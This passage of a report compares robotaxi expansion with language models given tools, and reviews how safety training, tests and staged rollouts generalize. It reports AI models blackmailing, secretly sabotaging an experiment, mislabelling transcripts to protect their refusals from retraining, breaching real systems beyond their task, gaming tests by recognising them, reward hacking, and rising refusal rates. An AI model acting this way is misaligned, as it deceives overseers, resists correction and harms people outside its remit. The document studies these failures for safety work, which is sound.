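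Giving the model tools often changes the right response, as with the command that erases a disk. An agent that can edit a patient's record should look up the current dose, ask a doctor or wait. These are new skills for a model that has mainly learned when to refuse. In the earlier notation, a new language mostly changes *x*, while adding tools also changes p(y|x).

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the successful language studies tuned models in six or more languages before testing new ones, while most of the tool studies used models whose safety tuning had been largely chat. Tuning on a single kind of use left gaps in both cases. Plaut's experiment is the closest agentic equivalent to the language studies, because he trained on some agent tasks and tested on others. Safety transferred well there too, so more varied tuning may explain some of the apparent advantage of languages.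 But Plaut's test tasks came from the same collection as his training tasks, and the summer 2026 results suggest that safety transfers less well between agent tasks that differ more.

### Did the model miss the harm or act anyway?

A model may do harm in a new setting because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and proceeds anyway. The robotaxi recalls included both kinds of failure, since some cars missed a closed ramp while another detected flood water and drove on. Training on more examples of hidden hazards could help a model detect harm it would otherwise miss, but would do little for a model that already detects the harm and proceeds.

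The model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence. In the blackmail test, one model wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail" and then argued that its goal justified it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly," before secretly disabling the experiment it had objected to. These models evidently had the relevant facts. But written reasoning may not show what produced an action, so Lynch and colleagues treat it cautiously. A model's failure to mention a problem is even weaker evidence, because a model can register a problem without writing it down.

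Comparing the models' reasoning with their answers gives a rough idea of how common each failure is. Before training the models in six languages, Zhang, Yu and colleagues counted how often safe reasoning preceded a harmful answer in those languages. Dividing those figures by the total rate of harmful answers suggests that safe reasoning preceded about a fifth to a third of Qwen's harmful answers and half to two-thirds of Gemma's. Reasoning can count as safe without identifying any danger, so these shares may overstate how often the models recognized the harm.

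Zhang, Yu and colleagues also gave each model the reasoning it had written for the English version of the same request. The average rate of harmful answers hardly changed, falling from 16.1% to 16.0% for Qwen and from 8.4% to 8.0% for Gemma. Worse reasoning in the other languages therefore can't explain much of the gap. The models seem to have made too little use of the safety judgements they had already reached.

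As described earlier, models sometimes write a refusal while making the forbidden tool call, which supports the same conclusion. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found this contradiction in all six models they tested, including 219 cases where the instructions stressed safety. A model that writes a refusal has at least treated the request as one to refuse, so a complete failure to recognize harm is unlikely to explain the tool call.

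Measurements inside the models are harder to interpret. *Behavior Beyond Text* identified an internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker with tools than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. But this signal overlaps heavily with the signal for refusal, so a weak signal could mean that the model didn't detect the harm or that it wasn't going to refuse.

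The most convincing evidence comes from changing the model's reason to misbehave while keeping the facts the same. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When told that the "compliant" label would be used for this purpose instead, it was wrong in 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Simple misreading can't explain these differences because the transcripts were identical.

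Models seem to miss the harm more often in the fraud scenario. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped the founder mislead investors and never mentioned a problem. In others, it identified the fraud and either refused or warned the investors without permission. GPT-5.5 can therefore recognize the fraud, but doesn't do so reliably. Lynch and colleagues conclude that models generally complied with harmful requests because they failed to detect the harm, while models that acted against their operators had usually identified a harm and were trying to prevent it.

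A model may also judge its actions using false information about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Their assigned task was to break into simulated systems, and doing this to real systems was a serious breach. To avoid the harm, the models would have had to notice that their instructions were wrong.

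## Training safety behaviour that reaches further

Developers can try to extend a language model's safety to new settings by training it on cases it failed, teaching it reasons for acting well, training it on documents about its principles, or using a wider range of training environments. Each approach has helped in at least one experiment. Training on failed cases can improve test results without improving behaviour much elsewhere. Teaching reasons in chat has also made models safer when they work with tools. No published method has made a model reliably safe in settings far from its training.

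### Rehearsing the failed cases

Anthropic first tried to remove the blackmail behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios modelled on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. In each, the AI has a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well, or 30 million tokens (words or parts of words), and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests.

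The researchers then improved the explanations in the training answers. They instructed Claude, which wrote the answers, to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the answers, which worked through the ethics of the situation. In one answer, Claude points out that changing performance data would be falsification and plans to object through proper channels instead. The best such training set reduced harmful actions to about 3%, and a larger version reduced them to about 1%. Comparisons using 8,000 transcripts from each set gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement.

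### Advice on other people's dilemmas

A much smaller set of ordinary conversations worked as well as the largest set of near copies. In each conversation, a person asks Claude for advice about a reasonable goal that they could achieve by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. For example, the security architect of a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attackers move faster than staff can respond. Claude, which has no tools and nothing of its own at stake, declines to pick a limit, asks what caused an earlier automated outage and suggests ways to speed up approval.

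| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More near copies with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

The last row shows that the results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewrite, the training achieved almost nothing. A developer who pairs dilemmas with merely sensible answers may therefore see little benefit.

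Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised this advice itself, so it could evidently explain why people shouldn't break rules to reach a goal, even though it broke them in about a fifth of its own test runs. The training seems to have made the model act more consistently with the ethics it could already explain. That fits the earlier evidence that models make too little use of safety judgements they have already made.

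The advice was also closer to the tests than its format suggests. To generate it, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them (a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests) and asked for relevant principles. The conversations therefore changed the setting but targeted the same fault as the tests. They show that a lesson can carry over from advice to action, but are weaker evidence about faults that nobody had in mind.

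### Why near copies fixed the test but not the audits

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near copies did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of even the model trained on 85 million tokens of near copies with ethical reasoning. Good explanations were apparently not enough when every example came from the same kind of situation.

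The likely reason is that near copies share too many features with the test. In both, the AI's instructions give it a goal, something threatens that goal, and an unethical shortcut is available. A model can behave well by learning "don't harm people to reach a goal" or by learning "don't take the shortcut in this kind of story". Either rule produces a perfect score in training and on the test, just as going right got the CoinRun agent the coin. The audit, however, includes situations where only the broader rule helps. The advice conversations lack most of the test's features, so a model that improves on the test after training on them has probably learned something closer to the broader rule.

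A model might also learn to recognize tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on near copies. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it "had just realized when it was being tested". It is unclear whether the near copies taught it to recognize tests.

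Training on near copies of a test also makes a good score on it poor evidence of how the model behaves in other situations, and the developer loses a way of finding the problem. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a specific wording that gets past a model's refusals.

Training against several tests can work better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train away ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents worked on one fault at a time but had to improve several benchmarks at once. They used three benchmarks for privacy violations, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The best methods also reduced the faults on a held-out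 benchmark, in audits with many turns of conversation, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

A rule tied to the features of one benchmark would probably fail on the others, so using several benchmarks discourages such rules. But because the agents tackled each fault separately, the study doesn't show that training against deception would also prevent sabotage.

### Documents about principles

Developers can also intervene before a model learns to chat. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and stories based on its constitution, then trained a model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Training on a large collection that emphasized stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues believe that a model falls back on what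 it learned in pretraining where its safety tuning has gaps, which would explain why better documents help.

A model could memorize its constitution without acting on it. The researchers checked for this, and models that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions and the blackmail test. This is only suggestive, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text might improve recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn what its character is supposed to believe without fully adopting those beliefs.

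*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that documents can determine what a model learns from later examples. A Model Spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave, and midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model on different specs. Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a belief in affordable goods and the other by a fondness for American culture.

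Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the copy with the affordability spec preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Testing them only on cheese would have revealed little of this difference. Examples of refusal in chat are also ambiguous, because a model could generalise from them in different ways.

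Li and colleagues next wrote a spec explaining why an AI shouldn't protect itself or its goals at other people's expense. They then fine-tuned models on single-turn chats and tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
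| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents and chats together worked much better than training on either alone. With up to 80,000 chats that included written reasoning, however, Qwen3 eventually did as well without the documents. Both methods then had almost no failures, so this test could no longer show a difference between them. The documents may therefore mainly reduce how many examples a developer needs. Li and colleagues estimate that models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for comparable results.

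They also compared explanations with more detailed rules. All the specs in this experiment contained the same five rules, but one added the reasons for each rule and another added sub-rules of the same total length. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but reasons were better at stopping the models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons.

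### When documents made no difference

A similar method mostly failed in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good AIs did best and the one trained on bad AIs did worst, as expected. On agentic tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. In chat, both models trained on the documents did at least as well as the third, and on one benchmark the model trained on bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on good AIs.

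Several differences could explain why this failed where Anthropic's documents helped. OpenAI deliberately left out safety tuning, while Li and colleagues needed fine-tuning on good behaviour to get the full benefit. OpenAI's documents also described the choices of fictional AIs rather than a set of principles for the model itself.

The later training also differed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but they used environments meant to make the model harmless. OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, and did not reward the model for keeping what it had learned about safety. Anthropic has used its methods in every released model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, so the benefit may also last through ordinary training. But Anthropic also changed other parts of those models' safety training,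 so it is hard to say how much the documents contributed.

### Wider training environments

Anthropic found that even superficial variety in training helps. Most of its reinforcement-learning environments for safety consisted of a harmful request in chat, with little or no other instruction. Kutasov and colleagues kept the requests the same but added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied instructions. The tools were never useful for the task, so the model still had no practice as an agent, but it improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests by a small but significant margin.

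As with the game levels and varied prompts discussed earlier, this probably worked because it weakened a coincidental pattern in the training data. If safety training never mentions tools, a model can learn to be careful only when none are listed. Listing tools in some of the examples makes that rule less reliable. This is easy to do and can be combined with the other methods, but it can't teach the new skills that an agent needs.

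### OpenAI's training in beneficial behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, provides the best evidence that safety can spread from narrow training. The researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. They generated difficult conversations in twelve fields, from medicine to creative writing, and scored a model's answers against criteria written for each conversation. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement-learning data. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on standard data.

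The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. Training in beneficial behaviour didn't reduce its scores in science, mathematics or programming.

In a narrower experiment, a model trained on new conversations that all concerned health beat the baseline on 17 of 19 benchmarks, 14 of them significantly. Its score on a test of cheating in impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher is better), although it had trained on no new coding examples. It gained only 3.7 points on a general test of misaligned answers, which could be chance. When the researchers instead left out health and science, the model still improved on health and mental-health benchmarks.

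These conversations were all about health, but the training rewarded behaviours such as honesty and caution. A model should answer honestly whether the question is about a drug trial or a failed software test, so the rule for choosing a response hardly changes. The experiment is therefore more like moving safety tuning into a new language than giving a chatbot tools for the first time.

### How far the baseline and measures can be trusted

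The two models shared 95% of their training data and used the same amount of computing, so extra training can't explain the difference between them. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same new conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. That model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative benchmarks, whereas the original method improved results on seven. The gains evidently depended on the reward, because exposure to difficult conversations was not enough to produce them.

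The significance tests measure only how much scores vary between questions, so they can't be used to estimate how much the result might change if the researchers trained both models again. The trained model also scored 30.5% on a software-engineering benchmark, compared with 23.4% for the baseline, so part of its better behaviour may come from greater general ability.

More frequent refusals account for some of the gains. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment benchmarks and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The table shows several benchmarks, and its last column compares only questions that neither model refused.

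| What the benchmark tests | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trained model | Change in score where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Users' emotional reliance on the model | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Answers to medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Deception while using tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Secretly breaking rules or underperforming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
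| Deception found in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

Jagadeesh and colleagues report that, even with refusals removed, the model improved on 19 of 20 benchmarks, with an average gain of 0.110. But seven of the 20 measure the same traits the model was trained on. Those seven improved by an average of 0.20, and the other 13 by 0.06. The training therefore still transferred to unrelated tests, but much less than the overall average suggests. Removing refusals may understate this transfer, since refusing is sometimes the right answer.

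The coding result also depends on the measure. In a separate analysis of impossible coding tasks, the two models misbehaved at almost the same rate, 49.7% and 47.3%. The overall pattern is convincing because it appears across so many benchmarks, but the size of any single gain is unreliable.

### When narrow training spreads harm

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found it in models that learned to exploit flaws in their training's scoring. These models began trying to sabotage safety work at about the point in training when they learned the exploits.

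Jagadeesh and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell afterwards. In models without the beneficial training, behaviour outside medicine got worse by about as much as the medical answers did.

| Test | Fall without beneficial training | Fall with beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, a test of health answers | 0.35 | 0.31 |
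| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The beneficial training seems to have contained the damage, but this comparison is weaker than the main one because the model without that training had not yet been through any reinforcement learning. Any long period of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

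A common explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training selects among them. Training on bad medical advice would favour a careless or malicious character, who would also write insecure code and lie. In support of this, Wang and colleagues (2025) found internal signals associated with such characters, and strengthening those signals made models misbehave on a wide range of tasks. Rewarding honesty in medicine might likewise favour an honest character who doesn't cheat at coding.

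The apparent reason for an action also affects what a model learns from it. Wichers and colleagues (2025) told models to misbehave during training, and the models misbehaved less often once those instructions were removed. A bad answer given on request is weaker evidence about the character of whoever gives it. This resembles the result for near copies, where the same good choices had different effects depending on the accompanying explanation.

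### Does alignment training generalize poorly?

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This can be true even though one method improved results on over 80% of benchmarks.

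A model can improve and still be unsafe. After OpenAI's training, misbehaviour on the test of deceptive tool use fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. A researcher looking for transfer would count that as a success, but the remaining rate would be too high for an operator deciding whether to use the model. The model also showed no significant gain on 23 of the 53 benchmarks (43%), despite its good average.

Most benchmarks are also fairly close to the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares them to testing a fork-recognition system on a new fork of similar design, photographed from familiar angles. Real use may be more like showing the system a two-pronged wooden fork from below. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 benchmarks built from real user conversations, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. But distance from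 the training data is only one possible explanation, because real conversations may simply have left less room for improvement.

The word "often" also matters in Lindsey's judgement. Published successes are usually the best of many attempts, and the same papers contain failures. Neither Kutasov and colleagues' first set of near copies nor their advice without its final rewrite helped much. If most safety training resembles these weaker versions, it will usually generalize poorly even though a better version is possible.

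Another possible explanation is that training improves the assistant character wherever the model plays it, but has much less effect when the situation leads the model to play a different character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name, which fits this explanation. Researchers could test it by running a trained model through the same scenario under different names and roles. If the explanation is right, the benefit of training should shrink as the role becomes less like the usual assistant.

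Other training may also counteract safety training. Rewards for finishing difficult tasks can teach a model persistence that overrides caution, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during security testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and similar incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The effects of safety training could have carried over to those tests and still been too weak to prevent the harm.

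Teaching reasons has a further limit, because developers mostly judge its success by what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like that might give an excellent ethical explanation that has little influence on its actions. Anyone who tunes a model this way should check what it does with tools in situations that the training examples don't cover and their writers didn't anticipate.

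## Deciding how far to expand and when to stop

An operator should expand into a new setting in stages and decide before each stage which results would make it stop. A good record in the original setting can justify moving faster, but how much it should count depends on how well the system's safety has transferred in tests. The procedure below applies to both driverless cars and language models.

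| Step | Choice to make | Usual mistake | How the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Which harm, at what rate, compared with what? | Using one average for every kind of safety | The average stays good while the system keeps breaking a particular rule |
| 2. List what changes | Which situations become more common, are new, or need a different response? | Counting only a new city or customer as a new setting | Failures cluster around a road type, season or tool that nobody listed |
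| 3. Test on held-out environments | What should stay out of training? | Testing on near copies of training cases | Scores are excellent on the test and mediocre in wider audits |
| 4. Open in stages | How much use should each stage allow, and with which safeguards? | Opening the easy part first and treating it as typical | The failure rate jumps at the next stage |
| 5. Set stopping rules | Which results pause, narrow or end the expansion? | Deciding after an incident | A regulator stops the service before the operator does |
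| 6. Monitor | Which events should staff look for, and how? | Waiting for complaints | Outsiders find the failures first |
| 7. Reassess after each update | Which evidence does the new version need afresh? | Adding its results to the old total | A new fault appears where the record was longest |

### Stating the claim and listing the changes

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes two common standards for driverless cars. One requires a car to pose less risk than a modern car with a human driver. The other, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to do better than existing ones. The two standards differ greatly for a company whose cars are already much safer than human drivers. A new Waymo release could have five times as many injury crashes per mile as the fleet's average and still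 be below the human benchmark.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, considers human drivers a reasonable starting point. But he told Sataua that a company needs cars that are "magnitudes safer" if it wants to expand.

A testable claim for Denver might be that robotaxis on surface streets from December to March will have fewer than 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles and will stay stopped for school buses more reliably than human drivers. For a language model that gains access to a company's files, the claim might be that it will send data to the wrong person in fewer than one task in 5,000 and will always ask before deleting anything. Each claim includes both a rate and a rule because a system could meet the rate while still breaking the rule.

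The list of changes should sort them by the kinds of evidence they need. If a known situation merely becomes more common, the operator can keep its measured failure rate and put the new share into the formula for *R* given earlier. Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend a similar calculation that also includes severity:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (how often it occurs × chance of a crash × harm if it crashes)

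Unfamiliar situations have no measured failure rate, so they need new tests. Familiar situations that now require a different response need them most urgently. For a language model, these include most requests that it can act on once it has tools.

The list should also cover the people and tools that support the system, such as remote staff or filters. People who work in the new setting can often spot such differences better than the developer's engineers can. A pharmacist, for example, would know that some requests to change a dose need a doctor's approval.

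### Choosing what to hold out

The operator should hold out whole environments, such as a city, a family of languages or a type of tool, because if it sets aside a random tenth of the cases, the training data will still contain near copies of them. The held-out environments should differ from the training data in the ways on the operator's list. For example, a robotaxi company preparing for Denver's winter would learn little from holding out Tampa, where it rarely snows.

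One organization may not have recorded enough situations to do this well. Op den Camp and de Gelder note that weather, lighting and roads vary between countries, and that each group usually collects scenarios in a limited area. European research projects are therefore linking separate databases so testers can search them together. A company could then test its cars on situations someone else recorded in the place it wants to enter. The tests should include ordinary situations as well as hard ones, since a system tuned for emergencies may have become worse at routine driving.

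Engineers will want to train on the cases the system fails. That may improve the system, but those cases then become part of the home setting, so the operator needs another held-out set to check whether the improvement generalizes. For example, when Anthropic trained on near copies of the blackmail test, the test score improved but the wider audit results did not.

### How much the old record counts

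Suppose Waymo has driven 1 million miles in a new city without a serious-injury crash. Waymo's figures imply three such crashes in 271.3 million miles elsewhere. An operator can combine the two records with a power prior, which multiplies the old crashes and miles by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, a mile driven elsewhere counts as much as a mile in the new city, and at 0 it doesn't count at all.

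If every crash rate is equally plausible before the data arrive, and crashes happen independently, the highest rate that is still credible is

95% upper bound = G(1 + *w* × old crashes + new crashes) / (*w* × old miles + new miles)

where G(a) is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution with shape *a* and scale 1. Given these assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

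| Weight on old miles | Crashes counted | Miles counted (millions) | 95% upper bound, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 272.3 | 0.03 |
| 1/10 | 0.3 | 28.1 | 0.13 |
| 1/100 | 0.03 | 3.7 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The human benchmark is about 0.2. The cars are very probably safer than human drivers in the new city if the weight is a tenth, but they could be four times as dangerous if it is a hundredth. The conclusion changes at a weight of about a twentieth, even though every row uses the same crash data.

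The weight is the operator's estimate of how far safety transfers, so the operator has to base it on evidence about transfer, such as tests in held-out environments.

An operator can get some of this evidence from earlier expansions by treating each city in turn as new. In Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had 165 injury crashes in 241.6 million miles. At that rate they would have had about 14 in Austin and 6 in Atlanta, and they had 11 and 7. This supports giving the record from earlier cities a high weight for injury crashes, at least in similar cities that Waymo prepares in the same way. For serious crashes, the same method predicts only 0.4 in Austin and Atlanta together, so the absence of any there is almost no evidence about the right weight.

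An operator therefore has to get evidence about serious crashes by recreating dangerous situations in simulation or on a test track. If the system handles these situations about equally well in several held-out cities, the operator can easily justify giving miles from other cities a weight well above a twentieth. If the system's failure rate varies tenfold between cities, the operator should rely mainly on miles from the new city.

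Giving the old record a low weight makes the estimated crash rate less certain but doesn't raise it. If tests show that the system fails twice as often in the new setting, the operator should double the old crash count before weighting it. Each safety claim also needs its own weight. For example, the system's injury-crash record in Phoenix may deserve nearly full weight in Tampa, but its clean record with Phoenix school buses may deserve little if Tampa's buses or laws differ.

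### The same calculation for a chatbot with tools

A hypothetical company has reviewed 271,000 chat conversations and found three serious failures. It has also run 1,000 pilot tasks in which the model used tools, and found none. It will accept at most 0.2 serious failures per 1,000 tasks. These are the robotaxi figures with a thousand conversations or tasks in place of each million miles, so the upper bounds are the same. They are 0.03 serious failures per 1,000 tasks if a chat counts as much as a task, 0.13 if it counts a tenth as much, and 0.82 if it counts a hundredth as much.

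The evidence on transfer is much less favourable here. In the tests described earlier, Qwen3-14B was only slightly less likely to make a forbidden tool call if it had refused in chat, so a weight near zero would be prudent for that model. The bound is then 3 per 1,000, or 15 times the company's limit. A somewhat higher weight might be reasonable for Llama and Gemma, whose refusals in chat were better predictors of their tool calls.

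With a weight of zero, the company would need about 15,000 tasks without a serious failure to get below its limit. A car fleet would need months to collect the equivalent mileage in a new city. A company can run thousands of agent tasks in parallel, but making them realistic is difficult. Tasks are also less comparable with one another than miles are, because one task may involve hundreds of actions and a chat only a single answer. Ordinary tasks don't include determined attackers, so the company needs a separate test in which people try to make the model fail.

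### When the model recognizes the test

A language model can learn to behave well in tests without behaving well elsewhere. To such a model, a test is a familiar environment even if its scenario is new.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-known example. After it scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, researchers compared its internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on prompts that described a real user. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that subtracting this difference while the model ran seemed to stop it from treating the tests as tests, so Anthropic could try to measure misalignment again. Another talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that when researchers suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognizing the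 tests had caused some of its good behaviour.

Most tests are easy to recognize. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of cases in every group of traditional tests as tests, and labeled only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations that way. Its reasoning suggested that it often recognized tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions. But recognizing a test when asked doesn't mean a model will act differently in it. In tests for scheming, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment in 27% of runs.

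An improved score may therefore be hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and found much less misbehaviour than in its predecessors. But Argon also produced far more references to being tested, including a greeting to the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", and this made Apollo less confident in the improvement.

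Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models made the right choice less often in the tests than in real use. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its score substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered its score.

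A model that recognizes a test may behave more or less safely than it would in real use, so an operator can't correct the results by simply adding a safety margin. The operator can vary the signs that reveal a test, build tests from real use, and compare test results with what happens after release. That comparison requires real use, so the operator also has to use the first stage of an expansion to check whether the tests were accurate.

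### Harms too rare for a pilot

A pilot large enough to find common faults may be far too small to find serious ones. At the human rate of about 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, a million-mile pilot would have an 82% chance of having no serious crashes.

One alternative is to recreate rare events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about dangers that already kill people. But Chandler is in the Phoenix area, where Waymo has driven most, and a collection of human crashes doesn't include mistakes that only robotaxis would make, such as driving through cones into a closed freeway lane in a group of three.

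Language-model developers have the same problem despite having far more data. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its method is limited to behaviour that occurs in at least about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it.

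Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the imbalance. Suppose that 1% of conversations cause nearly all the failures. A developer who tested only those conversations would find failures about 100 times as fast, and could divide the measured rate by 100 to estimate the rate in ordinary use. But the developer has to know which conversations are risky. If a new tool makes a new kind of harm possible, old conversations may contain no sign of it.

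When neither method gives a low enough bound, the operator can limit the harm that one failure could do. A robotaxi company can stay off freeways, and a business can let a model draft payments but not send them. These limits let the operator gather evidence while mistakes do less harm, but they don't show that the system is safe.

### Opening in stages

Each stage should add one important difficulty, such as night driving or permission to edit files, so that the operator can tell what caused a rise in failures. Each stage should also last long enough to include the situations on the operator's list. An operator that tests for three sunny months in Denver will learn little about how its cars handle winter, however many miles they drive.

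OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which expanding access in stages worked. The company gave a limited number of staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying, so the way they behaved was a poor guide to what it would do.

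OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that could pause a session. Before restoring limited access, it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the missed actions to be low-severity. Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

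Replaying known failures is close to testing on near copies, so it was weak evidence about failures that nobody had yet encountered. The limited return to use was therefore at least as important as the replay. Use by staff is also an easier test than use by the public in some respects, because staff know the system and rarely try to abuse it. A company that moves from staff to customers should treat the move as another change of environment.

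### Setting stopping rules

A numerical stopping rule has to balance false alarms against missed problems. Suppose a robotaxi company expects 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's average, and agrees to pause if a new city has three in its first million. If the cars are as safe there as expected, the rule has a 3% chance of causing an unnecessary pause. If they crash as often as human drivers, at 3.77 per million miles, the chance of a pause is 73%. But if their crash rate is twice what the company expected, the chance is only 15%.

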